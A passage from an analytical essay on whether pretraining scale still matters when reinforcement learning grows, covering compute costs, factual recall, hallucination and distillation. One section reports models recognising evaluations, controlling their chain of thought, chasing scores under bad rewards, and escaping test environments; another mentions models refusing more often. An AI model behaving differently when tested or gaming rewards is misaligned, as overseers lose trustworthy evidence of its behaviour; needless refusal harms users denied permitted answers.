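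By the usual count of six FLOP per parameter per token, the larger model took four times as much pretraining compute as the original, while the extra data added only 20% to the original's compute. Per unit of compute, a modest amount of relevant text raised the gain from RL much more than a larger model did. The experiment supports the claim that a stronger base helps RL, but not that the pretraining run must be much larger. This is consistent with the chess results, in which the gain from RL depended more on tokens than on parameters.

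The mathematics test by Shen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages, and saved 14 versions between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each version, then trained it with RL on about 25,000 problems. Versions with more pretraining had a lower loss, scored higher on 500 held-out problems after RL, and improved faster as RL compute grew. Only the amount of pretraining varied, so the test cannot show whether a larger model would have done better.

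Still, the best model size may grow with the RL budget. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained agents from scratch to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. For each compute budget, they looked for the best balance between the agent's size, measured as compute per frame, and the amount of play. In both games the best size grew roughly with compute to the power 0.43 or 0.44, so with ten times more compute, the best agent was about 2.7 times larger. A law fitted to budgets up to 10^17 FLOP predicted the best size at 10^18 FLOP to within 3% in Craftax but overestimated it by 31% in Starpilot.

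If language models behaved the same way, RL on a model of fixed size would become less efficient as budgets grew, and developers would need new pretraining runs to produce larger models. But these agents had no pretraining to give them broad knowledge, and each learned only one game. Zheng and colleagues also found that a smaller agent temporarily overtook a larger one in Craftax. They suspect that the agents were giving up fighting for a more rewarding skill, entering a dungeon, which required no extra capacity. They doubt that a single scaling law can cover every RL environment.

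### From one billion parameters to the frontier

The models in these controlled experiments are far smaller than commercial ones. The longest pretraining run for Shen's mathematics model used about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 20,000 times less than Chow's estimate for GPT-4. The largest budgets in the chess pretraining sweep were 20 times smaller than that of the mathematics run. Shen and colleagues present their chess coefficients as a description of how pretraining and reinforcement learning interact, not as predictions for language models.

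Pretraining loss is also an unusually good guide in chess, because it measures how well a model predicts chess moves and RL then trains the model to find chess moves. A general-purpose model's loss averages over recipes, legal documents and computer code, so it can fall without the model improving at the tasks a developer chooses for RL. In the mathematics test, too, most of the pretraining text was about mathematics, the subject of the RL training. These experiments support the narrower claim that a lower loss on relevant text makes RL more productive.

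The best split for chess is even less likely to carry over to language models. In the researchers' fit, ten times more chess data removes about 79% of the loss that can be eliminated by adding data. The corresponding exponent for language, from the Chinchilla work, gives about 48%. Chess solutions can also be checked exactly, and a model can solve chess puzzles without much knowledge of the world.

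Exploration may also be less of a problem for frontier models on familiar tasks. DeepSeek's base model already solved 15.6% of AIME problems before RL, so RL had plenty of successes to reinforce. But developers are now applying RL to much longer tasks, where the chance of getting every step right is small. A stronger base model should help most on these tasks, but they are also where controlled experiments provide the least evidence.

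The direction of the effect is easier to generalise than its size. Better base models performed better after RL in chess, in the small mathematics models, in Cursor's experiment with a 30-billion-parameter coding model and in Meta's comparison of its 8-billion-parameter model with Llama 4 Scout. This is good evidence against the strict substitution view that enough RL makes the quality of the base unimportant. It is weaker evidence for the necessity view, since in several of these cases relevant data or more tokens improved the base without a larger model. A higher score after RL also doesn't settle which route is cheaper, because each attempt costs more to generate on a larger model.

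## How much more does reinforcement learning cost on a larger base model?

An RL run consists mostly of generating text and then learning from it, and both cost more per token on a larger model. The cost is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters, so a base model with ten times as many active parameters costs about ten times as much to train on the same rollouts. But a better base model may need fewer rollouts, and the cost also depends on the available chips.

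### Adding up the cost of a run

The number of tokens in an RL run is the number of tasks, times the rollouts per task, times the tokens per rollout. In the lecture that Patel recorded with Reiner Pope, Pope counts 2 FLOP per active parameter for generating each token and up to 6 if the model also trains on it. Many developers generate on some chips and train on others. The training chips then repeat the generating pass, and a token costs 8 FLOP per active parameter in all. This gives the formula:

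C_RL = Q × K × T × N × (2 + 6u)

Q is the number of tasks (counting repeats), K is the number of rollouts per task, and T is the number of tokens per rollout. N is the number of active parameters, and u is the share of tokens that the developer trains on. u can be below 1 because some rollouts provide no training signal. For example, the training system in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) skips any group of rollouts that all earned the same reward.

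DeepSeek's run used 5.3 million rollouts on a model with 37 billion active parameters. The estimates assume that rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens and that DeepSeek trained on all of them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that the run actually used 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute, and the last row starts from that figure. The right-hand column is for a hypothetical model ten times larger.

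| | 37 billion active parameters | 370 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 5.3 × 10^10 | 5.3 × 10^10 |
| Generating rollouts | 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Updating the model | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Total | 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Chip-hours at equal efficiency | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

At $2 per chip-hour, the smaller run costs $200,000 and the larger one $2 million. Both cost far less than GPT-4.5's pretraining, but software tasks can need rollouts of 200,000 tokens, which would raise the costs to $4 million and $40 million. Using ten times as many of these longer rollouts would raise them to $40 million and $400 million.

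Some costs do not grow with the model, so reinforcement learning on a tenfold larger model costs a little less than ten times as much. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) adds a third cost term for scoring the rollouts. This cost is negligible when a simple rule checks the answer, but considerable when a second model judges the reasoning. If scoring took 20% of the smaller model's budget and its cost stayed fixed, the larger model would cost 8.2 times as much.

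Wilhelm and Kao also compared models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters under equal FLOP budgets. The larger models got fewer rollouts and updates, and the best way to divide the budget depended on the model's size, the type of reward and the test. They trained only small add-on sets of weights, with two rollouts per question, so their results don't show which size a frontier developer should choose.

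### What the FLOP count leaves out

At about 10^15 operations a second, 100,000 chip-hours could supply 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. However, chips in an RL run spend much of their time waiting, and the DeepSeek example needed only about 4% of that total, or less if the rollouts were shorter than 10,000 tokens.

Chips spend the most time waiting during generation. In the formula, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP when u is 1, but in practice it takes about half the time or more. On a 32-billion-parameter model, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found that generation took 49% of each step's time, and 58% with longer reasoning. *BatchGen* (2026) puts the share at 60–80%. If a quarter of the FLOP takes half the time, chips are about a third as efficient when generating as when training, as Pope also roughly assumes.

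The main reason is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. To produce the next token, the chips must read the model's weights, and they can share that work across all the sequences they are generating at once. They must also read each sequence's stored context, which they cannot share. Pope models the time for one step as the longer of the computing time and the reading time:

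t = max( B × N / F , (N_total + B × L × k) / M )

B is the number of sequences generated together, N_total is the total number of parameters, L is the context length and k is the memory used per token of context. F is the chips' computing speed and M is their memory bandwidth. On current chips, F is about 300 times M. If the context is short enough to ignore, the two times are equal when B is about 300 × N_total / N. At smaller values of B, the computing units sit idle.

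For DeepSeek V3, Pope uses a ratio of total to active parameters of 8 and gets 2,400 sequences. His own parameter counts for the model, 700 billion and 37 billion, give a ratio of 19 and about 5,700 sequences. RL batches typically contain 256 to 1,024 sequences, according to *BatchGen*. By the higher figure, a copy of the model generating 512 sequences at a time would use about 9% of its computing capacity. In practice, *BroRL* (2025) nearly doubled the rate of generation on the same hardware, from 36.5 to 72.4 samples a second, by raising the rollouts per question from 16 to 512.

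The minimum batch depends on a model's sparsity, not its size, but a larger model needs more memory to hold its weights. With DeepSeek V3's ratio of total to active parameters, a model with 370 billion active parameters would have about 7 trillion in total, or 7 terabytes at one byte each. A server with eight H100 chips holds 640 gigabytes, so each copy of the model would need at least 11 servers, and the links between servers are about eight times slower than those inside them.

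A developer can put successive layers of the model on successive servers, but every token then has to pass through all the servers. Pope guesses that each hop between servers takes a few milliseconds, though he says he could be wrong by a factor of ten. With four groups of layers, the time per token might rise from 20 to 30 milliseconds. Adding chips would not remove this delay, because a model generates a rollout one token at a time. A 10,000-token rollout would take 300 seconds instead of 200, and a run of 5,000 steps that waited for each batch of rollouts would take 17 days instead of 12.

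The longest rollouts cause further delay. In the runs that *BatchGen* describes, the last eight or fewer sequences, each over 40,000 tokens long, took 30–80% of the generation time while most chips sat idle. Waiting wastes more chip time with a large model because each copy occupies more chips. Developers reduce idle time by generating rollouts continuously and sending new weights to the generating chips as soon as the weights are ready. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that this approach reached about the same performance ceiling with less compute. Some waiting usually remains. In *FlashNext-RL*, the training chips ran for 1,013 seconds in each cycle and then waited 331 seconds for rollouts.

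Experiments also cost more on a larger model, which was part of Epoch AI's explanation for GPT-5's smaller base. The RL scaling study used 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model, and would need about 4 million on a model with ten times the active parameters. Testing only on small models is risky because the results do not always transfer to larger ones. In the combined recipe, higher precision in the final layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but clearly helped Llama 4 Scout.

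### When a larger model pays for itself

If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its rollouts, it needs on average 1/p rollouts for each success. The cost per success is therefore proportional to

N × T / p

If rollouts are equally long, a model with ten times the active parameters uses less compute per success only if it succeeds more than ten times as often. If its rollouts are half as long, it must succeed more than five times as often.

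The larger model therefore cannot have a cost advantage on tasks that the smaller one already solves more than 10% of the time, because no success rate exceeds 100%. It is most likely to have one on long tasks, where small differences in reliability multiply. Suppose the smaller model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time and the larger one 95%, and a single mistake means failure. The costs in this table are in units of one rollout by the smaller model.

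| Steps in the task | Success rate, smaller model | Success rate, larger model | Cost per success, smaller model | Cost per success, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 2.9 | 17 |
| 43 | 1.1% | 11% | 93 | 91 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37,600 | 1,690 |

On 10-step tasks, each success costs almost six times as much with the larger model. The costs are equal at about 43 steps, and at 100 steps a success costs 22 times as much with the smaller model. With 16 rollouts for each 100-step task, the smaller model would succeed at least once on about one task in 2,400, so for most practical purposes it can't earn the reward.

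This calculation makes the smaller model look worse than it is on long tasks, because RL on shorter tasks can raise its success rate first. It also overstates the value of easy successes, since a group of rollouts that are all correct teaches the model as little as a group that are all wrong. The best number of rollouts per task may also differ between the two models, since *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that it varies with model capacity and problem difficulty.

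In the best measured comparison, Llama 4 Scout needed a sixth of the GPU-hours to overtake a model with about half as many active parameters. If Scout used about twice as many GPU-hours per token, it needed only about a thirteenth as many tokens. However, this advantage might not offset a tenfold increase in size.

### Sparse models and over-trained small models

Developers can avoid part of the cost by making models sparser, which adds total parameters without much more computation per token. Pope cited an older study in which a model with 370 million active parameters and 64 experts matched a conventional model with 1.3 billion parameters. The sparse model needed about 3.5 times less computation per token, but much more memory and, by the earlier formula, a larger minimum batch.

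The other response is to pretrain a small model on far more data than the Chinchilla rule advises. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, recommended this for models expected to serve about a billion requests. They trained 47 models, some on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found that quality kept improving with more data, but that scaling laws fitted at ordinary ratios overestimate how much the extra tokens help.

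Pope extended the argument to RL. He adds up the costs of pretraining, RL and serving users, and assumes that the total is lowest when the three are about equal. This is a rule of thumb that he did not prove. The number of active parameters appears in all three costs, so it cancels out. Patel, in *Reiner Pope*, a set of study cards on the lecture, gives the result as

D_pretrain = 1.5 × D_RL = D_serving

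where each D is a number of tokens. Pope then estimates that one frontier model serves 50 million tokens a second for two months, or roughly 200 trillion tokens. He guesses that such a model has 100 billion active parameters, for which the Chinchilla rule would prescribe 2 trillion pretraining tokens. Pretraining it on 200 trillion would exceed the rule by a factor of 100.

The chapter title in Patel's recording attributes this factor to RL, but the 200 trillion comes entirely from user traffic, so the factor would be the same without any RL. Shen and colleagues' extrapolation of their chess law gives some evidence on the effect of RL alone. When they counted only pretraining and RL, the best ratio of data to model size stayed close to the Chinchilla rule. Their calculation counts FLOP and ignores the low efficiency of generation, so it probably understates how much RL favors smaller models.

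Over-training produces a smaller model for the same pretraining compute. Pope's figures imply a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. With that compute, the Chinchilla rule would give a model with 1 trillion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. The over-trained model is ten times smaller, so each RL token takes a tenth of the compute. According to a forum comment, *65T tokens doesn’t get you to 1e26 FLOP with 100B active params?*, the loss of effective compute from over-training is relatively minor. The cost of RL is therefore a good reason to avoid very large models but a much weaker reason to stop increasing pretraining compute.

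A developer would still have to find the data. Pope's 200 trillion tokens are about 13 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3, so a large part of the total would have to be repeated or synthetic text.

### What rack-scale hardware changes

Since 2025, developers have been installing Nvidia racks in which 72 chips share fast links, instead of eight-chip servers. A GB200 rack has nearly twice the memory needed for the weights of the hypothetical 7-trillion-parameter model, which leaves room for the contexts of many rollouts. The chips can each read their share of the weights at the same time, so reading the weights also takes less time. Pope considers this gain in bandwidth more important than the extra capacity, since developers could already spread a large model over several servers.

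Racks mainly make total parameters cheaper. Each active parameter still needs 2 to 8 FLOP per token, so the tenfold difference in the worked example remains. Racks therefore suit very sparse models like Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 35 times as many total parameters as active ones. By the formula, RL on MAI-Base-2 costs about twice as much per token as on DeepSeek V3, though it has four times the total parameters. MAI-Base-2 would need about 10,500 simultaneous sequences to keep a rack's computing units busy, which suits a developer running RL at very large scale better than a small one.

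Patel suggested that racks explain why model sizes grew so slowly after GPT-4 and why Google, which has had large groups of linked chips for longer, seemed to be ahead in pretraining. Pope agreed that racks were "a huge unlock" but would not say how much they contributed to Google's success, because model design and data could also have played a part. Pope's company sells chips for this kind of work, and the Dwarkesh Podcast disclosed that Patel has invested in it.

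### Which inputs are public

Chip speeds, memory sizes and the dimensions of open models are public. So are the rollout counts and GPU-hours of a few RL runs. Prices give some indirect evidence about efficiency. Companies usually charge three to five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens. In the study cards, Patel infers that generating text uses about a fifth as much of a chip's capacity as reading it.

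For the leading closed models, the number of active parameters, the traffic, the pretraining tokens and the size of the RL runs are all guesses. Pope recalled his traffic figure from Google's announcements and divided it by about ten to allow for several models. Patel had heard a rumour that a frontier model trained on 150 trillion tokens, which is close to Pope's answer. If the traffic and the active parameters are each uncertain by a factor of two, the over-training factor could be anywhere from 25 to 400. Pope's implied pretraining run is larger than those of most Claude models released in 2026, which used less than 10^26 FLOP, so at least one of his inputs is probably too high for Anthropic.

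The break-even point depends most on how often a base model solves the training tasks before RL begins, which developers rarely publish. DeepSeek's base model scored 15.6% on the AIME. A model with ten times the active parameters could not have used less compute per correct answer unless it also wrote shorter answers, because even a perfect score would be only 6.4 times higher.

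## Which abilities depend on pretraining scale?

The break-even arithmetic applies to tasks that a model can practise and a program can grade. Large models also have a reputation for qualities that are harder to practise, such as knowing obscure facts, writing well and inferring what a user wants. If only pretraining can supply these, developers who want them will have to keep scaling up pretraining, however cheap RL becomes. The evidence that an ability depends on pretraining scale is strongest for factual knowledge.

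### Rare facts

A model that has learned arithmetic can add numbers it has never seen, but it cannot work out the year a particular museum opened and has to store it, which takes parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that storing a founding year takes about 9 bits, even for a model that can narrow it down to the last five centuries. Earlier experiments found that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual information per parameter.

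RL is a very poor way to teach a fact such as the year something happened. If 500 years are plausible and the model has no other clue, it has about a 3% chance of guessing the right one in 16 attempts. A single sentence of pretraining text can contain the answer, though a model usually needs to see a fact many times before it can repeat it. Li cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

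*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why model size and repetition in training both affect recall. A model holds far more concepts than it has separate directions to store them in, so they overlap and interfere with one another. A larger model has more directions, which reduces the interference, and a concept that appears often in training leaves a stronger trace. The model recalls the concept when its trace is stronger than the interference.

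They tested this by asking models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scoring each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

score = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training data. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula gives these scores:

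| Parameters | 100 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 1 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 40 billion | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 400 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The fit explains about 60% of the variation. Scores differed by as much as 0.23 between some models of equal size, so data and training methods matter too. Larger models often train on more text, so the most useful check is the Llama 3 family, whose main sizes Meta trained on nearly the same amount. The Llama scores rose by about 0.22 with each tenfold increase in parameters.

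Even very large models score poorly on very rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion total parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, though their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far larger than any model they tested.

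Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and found that each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score across 93 open models. Better training methods seem to have helped little. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by only about 0.13 points a month, which could be chance. If factual knowledge had compressed into smaller models as quickly as reasoning skill, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month.

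The test's design weakens the first of these findings. Li sorted the questions by which of six models, from small to very large, could answer them, and dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. Part of the link between score and size therefore comes from how the questions were selected. This problem affects the finding about time less, and size also had a strong effect in the reference test, which did not select its topics this way.

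Both studies found that a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge follows its total parameters more closely than its active ones. In Li's data, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in knowledge between such models, and active parameters explained 41%. A developer can therefore increase a model's capacity for facts without increasing computation per token in proportion, as Microsoft did with MAI-Base-2. Factual knowledge is a good argument for larger models, but a weaker one for a proportional increase in training compute.

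### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

A model may answer a question wrongly even if it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but fails to recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after seeing the text leading up to it. They then asked about the fact without that text, in two phrasings and in both directions, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

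GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall a quarter to a third when they answered without thinking first. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that reasoning models otherwise missed, and a much smaller share of those they had not stored. In Google's Gemma 3 family, by contrast, increasing model size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts not stored from 85% to 23%, though the larger model had more facts that it had stored but could not recall.

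Calderon's group, most of whom work at Google, conclude that future gains in factual accuracy may depend less on scaling than on making better use of what models already store. This is reasonable for facts found in Wikipedia, which developers are likely to prioritise in training, but less convincing for Li's hardest questions, some of which are about computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations.

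Li's scores support both sides. OpenAI's o3 answered 76.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 65.4%, although the two have almost the same pretraining loss. By Li's slope, a model would need about five times as many parameters to close that gap, so o3's reasoning or some other part of its later training probably made stored knowledge easier to retrieve. But across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, the average gain was only 2.3 points, and there was no gain on the most obscure questions.

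### Why RL can raise or lower false statements

A model that lacks a fact often answers anyway. Smith and colleagues could verify 22 of the 215 references they got from Llama 3.2 1B. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same 1971 book, listed with different publication years.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* claims that scaling up pretraining lowers the rate of such hallucinations. OpenAI's launch results on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, support the claim. The last column of the table is what remains after subtracting the right and wrong answers OpenAI reported.

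| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% |
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| o3-mini | 15% | 80.3% | 4.7% |

GPT-4.5 made fewer false statements than the other models because it knew more. It almost never declined to answer, so it was no better at admitting ignorance. The small reasoning model o3-mini got only 15% of these questions right, although it had far outscored GPT-4.5 in competition mathematics.

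GPT-4.5 answered 78% of questions correctly on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of public facts about people, while o1 answered 55% correctly, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. Their hallucination rates were nearly equal, at 19% and 20%. OpenAI later published different figures for o1, so the results for GPT-4.5 and o3, which come from separate system cards, are not directly comparable.

The later card does compare o1 with o3, which had about ten times as much RL. In the table that Willison (2025) reproduced, o1 was right on 47% of questions and hallucinated on 16%, while o3 was right on 59% and hallucinated on 33%. If both figures are shares of all questions, o1 answered 63% of them and o3 answered 92%. o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones because it attempted more questions, as OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* also explains. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand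 the cause.

The scoring rule is one possible cause. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that is only 10% sure still gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, so RL will encourage guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% for a 1-point penalty and 75% for a 3-point penalty. RL can therefore make the same base model produce more or fewer false statements. Calderon's group notes that published results on reasoning and factual accuracy also conflict.

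Training a model to be cautious makes it answer fewer questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% on Li's test, and Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%. Li attributes the drop to Anthropic's newer models refusing more often, which earns no credit on the test. Refusals also make it hard to compare current models from different companies. In Li's results, which run to June 2026, GPT-5.5 led the standard models with 82.6%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 80.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 79.5%.

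OpenAI's sequence of releases is more informative. GPT-5 scored 75.8% without thinking, GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 scored between 68% and 72%, and GPT-5.5 then gained at least 10 points. Li attributes the jump to a larger model. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, and Li infers them from the same scores, so the sequence is not independent evidence that size produced the gain.

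### Search instead of storage

Searching for a fact that someone has written down usually takes fewer resources than training a model large enough to remember it. A model with a search tool could look for the 32 works on rural school dropout in a few queries, whereas storing them reliably would take a model 20 to 30 times larger than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval for the rarest topics for this reason. Recall of obscure facts depends on scale more clearly than any other ability, but on its own it gives little support to the view that new pretraining scale-ups remain necessary.

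Search does not fully replace stored knowledge. A model must first recognise that it needs to look something up, and it is unlikely to search for a chemical reaction it has never encountered. o3-mini tried to answer about 95% of SimpleQA questions but got few right. A developer can train a model to search every time, but this makes answers slower and more expensive. Calderon and colleagues add that stored knowledge matters for fluency and for connecting facts across contexts.

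A model with access to the literature may still use it poorly. Anthropic had teams of experts work on biology problems with Claude Mythos 5.2 and found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and running analyses. But the model cited papers of only shallow relevance and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work, according to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

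### Writing, judgement and reading intent

Mythos 5.2 is also evidence about judgement, because it shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, the largest in Anthropic's range. If good judgement simply came with size, Mythos 5.2 should have had fewer failures of judgement. It may still have had fewer than a smaller model would.

Direct comparisons of large and small models are scarce. OpenAI's testers generally preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's, but they chose GPT-4o, a much cheaper model, more than a third of the time even on professional questions, where GPT-4.5 did best. OpenAI published little about how the test worked and did not say whether the testers knew which model had written which answer. In Karpathy's polls, voters did not know which model was which, and they generally preferred GPT-4o's answers.

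Neither comparison isolates the effect of pretraining, because OpenAI also changed the later training that teaches a model to understand people's needs and intent. For GPT-4.5, it developed ways to do this training with data derived from smaller models. That training may partly explain why users felt the model understood their intent better.

Most other claims for large models rest on personal impressions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Mowshowitz reported a step change from Anthropic's smaller models. He found nearly all of Fable 5's comments on one of his drafts correct, and he had not thought it worthwhile to ask earlier models for comments. He is an experienced reviewer, but he knew which model he was using, and Fable 5 was newer as well as larger, so the improvement may not be due to scale.

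Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reviews a smaller model, which cost half as much as Fable 5 and scored slightly higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (162.1 against 161). He thought most tasks did not need the elusive quality he calls "big model smell", but suspected that size still helped with the hardest ones. Unlike Mythos 5, Opus 5 could not string together many software exploits. But Anthropic had deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cyberattacks, which may explain the difference instead of size.

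Writing has the weakest case for depending on pretraining scale. In *AI #196*, from late November 2026, Mowshowitz still judged AIs "remarkably bad" at it after a year of larger models.

### Do RL gains stay where answers can be checked?

Some researchers expect RL to mostly improve mathematics, code and similar fields, because good judgement is hard to reward automatically. Former OpenAI researcher Andrew Ho argues that most work depends heavily on context and is hard to turn into a task that a program can grade, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. A developer can record how an expert solved a problem, but often cannot tell whether a different approach would have worked, so it cannot reliably score a model that tries one.

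Ho reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds on only about 30% of complex bioinformatics analyses. He expects developers to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data, and he is selling such datasets himself. His argument does not support the view that new pretraining scale-ups remain necessary, because he says scaling alone will not fix the problem.

Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that early language models seemed to generalise because they had trained on such a broad body of text, and that newer ones are becoming specialists. He says their programming and mathematics keep improving while their language and simple logic stagnate or get worse, though he puts his confidence at only about 40%. If he is right, models get their breadth from pretraining. But that breadth may come from the variety of the text, in which case a larger model trained on the same text would not necessarily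 gain much.

Some evidence suggests that RL gains transfer to subjects the models weren't trained on. Reasoning models learn to think at length largely from mathematics and code, yet in Calderon's tests thinking helped them recall facts about bands and buildings. This is only suggestive, because developers may also have trained them on factual questions. Mowshowitz reported that Opus 5 was much better than Opus 4.8 at cyberattacks, which Anthropic had avoided in training Opus 5. The improvement could have come from RL on ordinary programming or from a better base model.

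Chetan Rane of Scale AI told Kantrowitz that RL generalises only to some extent, though he gave no measurements. He also said that developers' models were diverging more than they had been a year earlier as each company chose which activities to emphasise, which one would expect if transfer is limited. RL probably improves a model beyond the tasks it practises, but not enough for a developer to neglect the other tasks it cares about.

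### Misalignment scores and model size

Anthropic's figures suggest that larger models may also behave better. According to IT之家, Jared Kaplan's essay of 4 December 2026 reported automated misalignment scores that fall as the pretrained model grows. IT之家 attributes the scores to Anthropic's recent system cards. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour in the tests. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the largest, 2.67.

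Four models would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24, so the pattern is suggestive but not strong. Each model also had its own later training, which Anthropic could have done more carefully for its larger models, so the pattern could come from that training, from size, or from both.

Kaplan cautioned that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. If, for illustration, every model scored 3.3 when it did not recognise a test and 2.3 when it did, a model that recognised 11% of tests would average 3.19 and one that recognised 63% would average 2.67. Recognition alone could then explain the whole difference between Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, even if the models behaved identically when nobody was testing them.

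A stronger base model may also be harder to supervise. Kaplan acknowledged that it can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it in a readable chain of thought, and that Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling the content of its chain of thought when asked. But he expected a limit on pretraining to lead to heavier RL, which he warned is also risky because badly designed rewards can directly teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He thought developers could still catch specific misconduct, such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if they made their independent monitoring models more capable as the models they monitor grew.

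## Is a large model worth pretraining if it is only used to teach smaller ones?

A developer can benefit from a large model without selling access to it, by using it to train smaller models that cost less to run. In this process, called distillation, the large model is the teacher and the smaller one is the student. If good small models depend on large teachers, developers will have to keep scaling up pretraining even if no customer uses the largest models directly.

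### How a teacher passes on its abilities

The oldest method trains the student on the teacher's full output probabilities. Ordinary text shows a model only which token came next, such as "cup" in "She poured the tea into the cup". A teacher might give "cup" a probability of 0.6, "mug" 0.3 and "car" almost nothing, so the student also learns that "mug" was a good guess and "car" a bad one.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist and a co-inventor of distillation, said in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that this extra information makes it useful to train a small model on the same data many times. That helps a developer who is short of text. But the teacher has to process every token the student trains on, and the developer normally needs the teacher's weights to see all the probabilities.

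A student can also train on text that the teacher writes. This requires only the teacher's outputs, so any API customer can do it. With enough text the student learns the same probabilities, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, but it practises only in situations that the teacher gets into. If a student makes a mistake at 1% of steps, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps, and from then on it faces situations that its training text never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this mismatch, according to Song and Zheng's *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026).

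In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own attempts and the teacher scores every token. The penalty on a token is the natural logarithm of the student's probability divided by the teacher's. It is 2.3 if the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, and zero if both gave it the same probability. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalized the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

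This method largely avoids the shortage of information that Ord described in RL. The developer needs either the teacher's weights or a service that returns the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher did not write.

On-policy distillation also takes little compute. Alibaba's Qwen team started with a student that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a model-training service, raised an 8-billion-parameter student's score from 60% to 70% with about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, half of it for a 32-billion-parameter teacher. It estimated that reaching 70% by training on more teacher-written text would take about 30 times as much compute, including the compute to write the text. None of these figures includes the compute used to build the teacher.

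### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta has published the clearest account of a very large model used as a teacher. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, each with 17 billion active parameters, and previewed Behemoth, which had 288 billion active parameters and nearly 2 trillion in total. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) calls the two smaller models Meta's best yet "thanks to distillation" from Behemoth.

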